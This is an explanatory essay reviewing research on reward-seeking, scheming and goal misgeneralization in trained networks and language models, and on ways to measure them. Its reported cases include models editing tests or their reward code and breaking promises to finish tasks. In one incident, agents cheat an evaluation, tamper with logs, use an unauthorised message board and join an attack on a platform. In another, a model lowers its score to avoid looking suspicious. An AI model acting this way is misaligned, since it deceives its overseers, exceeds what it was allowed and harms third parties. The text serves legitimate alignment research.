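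Slightly varying the coin's position during training changes the result. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the networks became much better at finding it elsewhere. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), varying the coin's position within the rightmost fifth of each level was enough for the network to find coins anywhere. When the coin is not always at the end of the level, a network that goes for the coin earns more reward than one that goes to the end, so training can favour going for the coin.

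Armstrong and colleagues tried to resolve the ambiguity without giving the network any reward in the new levels. Their algorithm compared images from the old and new levels and produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end. A person then chose between them. After further training on the chosen function, the network got the coin 71.70% of the time. With no human choice, the network maximised the average of the two functions and got the coin 65.42% of the time.

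Even "the right-hand end" is ambiguous, because a network might be heading for the wall there or just moving right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the network went through on all 114 occasions when it reached the wall. They also found that the critic's estimates of future reward were highest just before the wall, and that whether a coin was present made no discernible difference to them. The actor therefore pursued neither the coin nor the place the critic rated highest. The critic's estimate may be the utility that the actor is trained to increase, but the frozen actor can still pursue something else.

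In another of their games, the network earned a reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful for getting the reward. In test levels with twice as many keys as chests, the frozen network went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, even though the extra keys could no longer earn it any reward.

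This doesn't show that the CoinRun network has a utility node for moving right. The network has no memory, so if we reversed the controls, we would expect it to keep pressing the same button and run left. It would then not be an agent by Kenton and colleagues' definition. Langosco and colleagues use a looser standard. They compare how well a path can be predicted from a goal and from a fixed rule that picks each move based on what is directly in front of the agent. In a test with artificial paths, their method assigned a probability above 0.999 of being an agent to a policy that always walked to the goal's old location, and only 0.07 to a policy that had memorised one route and moved at random elsewhere.

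### Motives that earn the same reward

The CoinRun network could pursue only things in the game. A language model that knows it is in training could also aim at the reward, or at what happens after the reward. In December 2025, Alex Mallen and Buck Shlegeris proposed the behavioral selection model, which puts all these possibilities into one causal graph. It follows a cognitive pattern, meaning some recurring computation that drives a network's actions. In simplified form, the graph is a chain:

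$$\text{actions} \to \text{task outcomes} \to \text{reward} \to \text{influence in deployment} \to \text{later consequences}$$

Influence in deployment means that the pattern still helps to choose the network's actions once people use it. Patterns whose actions in training cause them to be selected are more likely to have this influence. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes three families of patterns that could do equally well:

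- Fitness-seekers value influence in deployment for itself, or something just before it in the chain, such as reward.
- Schemers value a later consequence, such as long-term power, and want influence as a means to it.
- Kludges are mixtures of motives from earlier in the chain, such as flattering users and writing the expected test answers into a program.

In an ideal case, all three families behave identically throughout training, and we can draw them as the same chain with the utility node in different places. Their behavior can differ when the links in the chain change. Suppose we convince a model that it can set its own reward to the maximum, but that we will then withdraw it from use. Redwood Research calls this an honest test if the offer is true. A model that values reward should accept, while one that values influence in deployment should decline, as should a schemer that needs that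 influence. A kludge has no single goal, so its response depends on which of its habits the situation triggers.

Ordinary training can also favour an action that doesn't earn the most reward. Many methods limit how much a single update can change an action's probability, so beyond some point a larger reward has no further effect. Suppose the limit is reached at a reward of 1. A safe action always earns 1, while a gamble earns 10 with probability 0.2 and otherwise nothing. The gamble earns 2 on average, so a reward-seeker should take it. But under the limit a reward of 10 has the same effect as a reward of 1, so the gamble counts for only 0.2 on average and training favours the safe action. Redwood Research suggests that such limits could select for patterns that pursue their own influence instead of reward.

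Redwood Research gives a reason to expect fitness-seekers more than schemers. Training might favour either one over a network with many separate habits, because each has a single goal that applies everywhere. But a schemer also needs reasoning that connects its long-term goal to reward. If training never exercises the part of this reasoning that would lead the schemer to stop seeking reward, that part may fade, leaving a network that seeks selection without any further purpose. This argument is speculative, and Redwood Research considers it far from certain that fitness-seekers will arise at all.

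Mallen clarified in 2026 that the nodes are possible real-world consequences of a pattern's actions, including the pattern's own influence in deployment. Mallen also accepted an objection from a commenter, Habryka, that the causal model leaves out reflection. A network that thinks about its goals may change them, and this could matter more than selection during training. For example, a system that mostly wants reward now but cares slightly about the distant future might come to care more about the future, because only that goal gives it a reason to shape what it will want later. Mallen also expects AI systems to pass motives to each other through shared memory and communication, much as people acquire motives from their culture. The graph covers neither process, so we can't use it to predict what a system will pursue after months of use.

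### When reward-seeking spreads

Earning the same reward isn't enough to explain why one motive would become common. A toy model from 2026 treats this as a race. In each attempt at a task, a network either reasons about its reward, with probability $p$, or relies on skills specific to that task. It succeeds with probability $r$ in the first case and $\ell$ in the second, so its average reward is

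$$\mathbb{E}[R] = p\,r + (1-p)\,\ell$$

The gradient that makes reward-seeking more common is $p(1-p)(r-\ell)$, the same formula as for the network with two actions. It is tiny when $p$ is small. The task-specific skill $\ell$ also improves during training, and if it overtakes $r$ before reward-seeking becomes common, further training makes reward-seeking rarer.

Training on many kinds of task can change the outcome, because reward-seeking learned on one task may transfer to all the others, while a task-specific trick may not. Suppose reward-seeking transfers perfectly and has a constant success rate of 90%, while task-specific skills start at 50% and don't transfer. A network that initially seeks reward in 1% of its attempts must then train on about 60 kinds of task for reward-seeking to take over, and one that starts at 0.1% must train on nearly 600. With a single kind of task, $\ell$ passes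 90% while reward-seeking is still rare.

Simulations of the full toy model, with as many as 10,000 varied tasks, show the same pattern. The rarer reward-seeking is at the start, the more varied the tasks must be for it to become dominant. But this assumes that reasoning about reward helps on average and transfers at least as well as other skills. Ordinary skills such as arithmetic can transfer too, and reasoning about a grader takes computation that a network could use for the task. Nobody has yet measured these quantities in a real training run, so the toy model's thresholds shouldn't be used to forecast when a real model will become a reward-seeker.

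### Training in opposed beliefs

In July 2026, OpenAI and Apollo Research published a way to measure reward-seeking in language models. The full paper is *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), who also wrote a shorter account, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026). They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends causally on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. A grader here is any process that scores or monitors the model's outputs, during or after training.

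An obvious way to test what a model pursues is to write the grader's preferences into the prompt, though a capable model may recognise this as a test. In one case, a model chose what users wanted, but its stated reason was that graders would reward siding with users.

Højmark and colleagues instead changed the models' beliefs by training them further on synthetic documents, such as invented news articles, textbooks and internal memos, written as if some claim were true. One set described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way to build a list in the programming language Python. The opposite set described a grader that rewards explicit loops, which do the same job in more lines. The documents covered only what the grader rewards and never showed an AI model acting on it, because the models being trained could otherwise have copied the behaviour.

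Changing only the belief about the grader turned out to be misleading. A model that learns that the grader rewards comprehensions may conclude that users want them too, and write them for the users' sake. In early trials, models trained to please one party responded about equally to documents about any of the others. So each later experiment set two parties against each other. One copy of the model learned that the grader $G$ rewards a feature $f$ while another party $D$ prefers its opposite. A second copy learned the reverse. If $R$ is how often a copy's output has the feature, the measure is

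$$\text{gap} = R(G_f, D_{\neg f}) - R(G_{\neg f}, D_f)$$

Suppose a model writes comprehensions in 70% of its programs when the grader rewards them, and in 30% when users prefer them but the grader rewards loops. The gap is 40 percentage points in the grader's favour. A model that followed only the users would have a negative gap. If the documents made comprehensions more common just by mentioning them often, the effect would occur in both copies and largely cancel out.

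The other party was the users of language models, OpenAI's leadership, or a fictional European law that the researchers expected models to care little about. Besides comprehensions, the researchers tested preferences between single and double quotation marks and between two ways of handling errors. Each party's documents for a given preference came to about 10 million tokens (pieces of text), so each copy trained on about 20 million. Most results use log-odds instead of percentages, because percentages near 0% or 100% have little room to move, which can hide a shift.

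### Results from a training run

The researchers first checked the method on three versions of gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model. They had trained one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, every version's gaps favoured the party it was trained to please. On three other sets of tasks, the version trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to its weaker training and the original model's existing lean towards the grader, but the method can still miss the party a model was trained to please.

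They then tested four checkpoints from a reinforcement learning run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The run aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Each checkpoint needed 36 retrained copies, one for each combination of three coding features, six pairs of parties and two directions of belief. Averaged over 14 sets of coding tasks, the grader's lead over each of the other three parties grew from the early to the late checkpoint. The estimated probability of an increase was above 0.999 in each case. The gaps between pairs that didn't include the grader changed comparatively little.

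The rise was clear on short Python tasks, but the evidence was mixed on a set of programming exercises that the model solved as an agent. On a third set, which combined coding with ethical dilemmas, the gap between grader and users more likely shrank than grew.

The largest effect concerned honesty. In one task, the model can finish its work only with a certain editing tool, but it must first promise a supervisor never to use it. The researchers trained one copy of each checkpoint to believe that the grader rewards finishing tasks while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty, and another to believe the reverse:

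| How often the model broke its promise | Grader rewards finishing the task | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early checkpoint | 40% | 24% |
| Late checkpoint | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, or from about 0.7 to 4.2 in log-odds. The late checkpoint also showed a much larger gap than the early one in a second task, which gave the model an incentive to falsify a report to regulators. Both sets of documents made the early checkpoint break its promise less often than before, perhaps because they all discussed honesty. This is a reason to compare the copies rather than look at either figure alone.

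Training that rewards cheating also increased the gap. Redwood Research had trained two models on coding tasks until they learned to edit the tests that checked their work. On short Python tasks, the average gap for comprehensions rose from 33 to 86 points in gpt-oss-120b, and from 2 to 15 points in Kimi K2.5, another open-weight model. Because the documents never mentioned the cheats these models had learned, the increase suggests a broader sensitivity to graders, at least in the first model.

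Højmark and colleagues checked several other explanations for the rise in o3. One was that the late checkpoint had learned the documents better. When asked directly, every checkpoint recalled the grader's preferences almost perfectly, though the late checkpoint mentioned them more often while working. The overall rise remained when the researchers kept only answers whose reasoning recalled the preferences correctly, although this left very few answers from the early checkpoint. The rise also remained among answers with reasoning of similar length, and when they used percentages instead of log-odds. The late checkpoint did not find the documents about the grader more believable than the other checkpoints did.

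These checks support the conclusion that the model really did become more sensitive to the grader on the tasks tested. They don't show how general the increase is, since the trend comes from one training run and mostly short programming tasks. The researchers haven't yet compared the grader with an authority more closely tied to coding, such as Python's official style guide. That comparison might reveal whether the late checkpoint had merely come to associate code with graders.

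### An arrow from the grader to the policy

We can interpret this study using the mechanism test, although Højmark and colleagues don't make this argument themselves. Let $A$ be the model's answer, $G$ the grader's approval and $L$ whatever follows from approval, such as an update to the weights or a decision to deploy the model:

$$A \to G \to L$$

The synthetic documents change the model's belief about the mechanism $\tilde G$, which determines how approval depends on the answer. The late checkpoint's behaviour then changes, which is evidence for an arrow from $\tilde G$ to its policy $\tilde A$. The test resembles telling a frozen model that its steering now works in reverse, except that the model acquires the belief through training. Training makes the test more convincing to the model but also changes its weights, so we have to assume that the documents altered only its beliefs.

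We can't tell from an arrow of this kind whether approval is the utility. The definition that Højmark and colleagues use deliberately covers both a model that values approval for itself and one that uses approval to protect some other goal. Both models would break the promise when they believe the grader rewards finishing the task. To distinguish them, we need to know whether the arrow is terminal, meaning that it remains when approval has no further effects.

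We could add a second belief to the experiment. Half the copies would learn that approval affects later training and deployment, as usual. The other half would learn that an automatic process deletes every score unread, so approval changes nothing. Within each half, the copies would have opposite beliefs about what the grader rewards. If the late checkpoint's 78-point gap stayed the same in the second half, the model would seem to value approval itself. If the gap disappeared there, the model would seem to pursue approval for its later effects.

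A gap that survives could also come from habit, so we would need the second check for a terminal arrow, which cuts the answer off from its effects. For the coding features, the documents could describe a program that converts every list to the same style before the grader sees it. A model that pursues approval then has no reason to choose one style over the other. If it still writes comprehensions whenever the grader supposedly rewards them, it resembles the toy car on the warped board, which changes direction in response to the cheese but not in order to get it.

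The hardest part would be making the model act on these beliefs. Højmark and colleagues found that models could recall a planted fact when asked and still fail to use it in a complicated task. Redwood Research also points out that a fitness-seeker may always act as if it is in training, however strong the evidence against this, because a network that stopped trying whenever it wrongly believed it was unobserved would have earned less reward. A fitness-seeker might therefore keep seeking approval after reading that the scores are deleted, even if it sought approval only for its effects.

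An honest test avoids part of this problem by giving high reward bad later effects instead of none. A model that accepts maximum reward in exchange for being withdrawn gives up everything it could have achieved through its influence in deployment. But a model that doesn't trust the offer may refuse it regardless of what it values. Redwood Research warns that training against failures on honest tests could teach a reward-seeker to disbelieve them, which would ruin the tests without removing the motive.

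### Chances to change the score

Researchers can also give a model access to its reward and see what it does. *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, a 2024 Anthropic study, trained a model on tasks that rewarded increasingly serious ways of gaming the score, from flattery to altering a checklist. The study then gave the model a new task in which it could edit the code that computed its reward. The model did so in fewer than one in 500 of roughly 33,000 trials. Turner cited this result in support of the 2022 prediction.

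The result makes it unlikely that this model prioritized reward above everything else and detected an easy way to get it. But a model could pursue reward and still leave the code alone, either because it hadn't detected the opportunity or because it predicted that someone would catch it. The few edits are also ambiguous, since a model trained to alter checklists might alter any file that looks like a scorecard. A second version of the task, in which editing the file has no effect on the reward and the model has that information, would show whether it made the edits to get reward.

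A far larger case arose by accident in July 2026, when OpenAI tested AI agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents found a way to cheat on every task within four hours, then spent days trying to trick the scoring program into accepting their cheats and tried to tamper with logs. About 1,200 agents that should have been isolated used an unauthorised message board, and about 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, the evaluation organisation METR, which investigated with Redwood Research, concluded that their main motive seemed to be learning how the scorer worked.

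This finding shows that the score influenced what the agents did. It doesn't show that knowledge of the scorer was a utility, because such knowledge is useful to any agent that expects to gain from a high score. It also doesn't show why the agents wanted the score. We would learn more by telling similar agents exactly how the scorer works. If they then stopped investigating it and used the information to cheat, the knowledge was a means to the score. If agents who believed that nobody would keep the scores also lost interest in them, the score was probably a means too.

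### What models write about their reasons

METR's conclusion about motive relies partly on what the agents wrote, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts examined were spoofed. Even a genuine transcript is weak evidence of a utility, because a model can act on a belief about the grader without mentioning it, and its written reasoning often doesn't match its final action.

On tasks designed to reveal reward-seeking, for example, the o3 checkpoints reasoned explicitly about the grader in 30–32% of transcripts but took actions aimed at the grader in 39–42%. In at least 7% of transcripts, they took such actions without writing about the grader. Training can widen this gap. In the small training run that Google reported in 2026, a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally affected the model's written reasoning, and the model mentioned shortcuts less often but did not take fewer.

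When a model mentions the grader in its reasoning, that reasoning can suggest a motive to test. In one evaluation, a user asked a late o3 checkpoint for a random odd number, but a block of stray data described a grader that rewarded even numbers. The model reasoned that it should satisfy the grader and answered 4. This is good evidence that the model used the description of the grader, especially if it gives an odd number when the block is removed. But it is not evidence that the model would still answer 4 if the grader's approval had no consequences.

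A model's reasoning about how its behaviour will look is harder still to interpret. Højmark and colleagues describe a case from Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos in which the model gained unauthorised access to the correct answers, then submitted a worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Giving up part of the score seems to be evidence that the score was not the model's utility. But if the model predicted that it would lose the whole score in an investigation, a slightly lower score was the most it could expect to keep. It may also have been avoiding detection for some other reason.

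### Editing what the network represents

If we can't rely on what a network writes, we can look at its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. Researchers have found activations that track a target and changed them to see whether the network's behaviour changes accordingly. This tests whether the activations help cause the behaviour, without retraining the network or moving anything in its environment.

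An early example used a maze-solving network trained by Langosco and colleagues. The network had learned to find cheese that was always near the top right-hand corner, and it often headed for that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023), Mini, Turner and colleagues found eleven channels, or groups of activations, that tracked the cheese's location. By editing these channels, they could partly steer the network towards places where there was no cheese. The network's representation of the cheese's location was therefore one cause of its route, but not the only one. This fits their conclusion that the network pursued different goals in different situations.

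Researchers at Anthropic have since applied the same idea to much larger models. Højmark and colleagues report that an activation monitor found signs that Claude Opus 4.8 was aware of a grader in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even though neither the prompt nor the model's reasoning mentioned grading. They also found that Claude Fable 5 internally represented easily exploited environments differently from harder ones, and that this difference grew during training. When they steered the model's activations away from its representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it received less reward in training.

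This suggests that Fable 5 used its representation of the grader to earn reward, but the edit could also have damaged other abilities that the tasks required. Researchers could test for damage by making an edit of the same size in an unrelated direction, and by running the model with the original edit on tasks that have no grader. Damage would be a poor explanation if the unrelated edit didn't lower the reward and the model did as well as before on the ungraded tasks.

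Even a clean result would not show whether the model values approval for its own sake or for what it leads to. In the maze network, changing where the network represents the cheese is like moving the cheese, which changes the network's belief about its target but not how much it values the target. Similarly, an edit that makes a model act as if there were no grader removes the opportunity to gain approval, which would change the behaviour of any model that seeks approval for any reason. To test for a utility, researchers would need to leave the representation of the grader intact and edit the representation of what approval leads to, such as the model's deployment. If the model could still predict what the grader would reward but no longer acted on it, approval was probably a means to an end.
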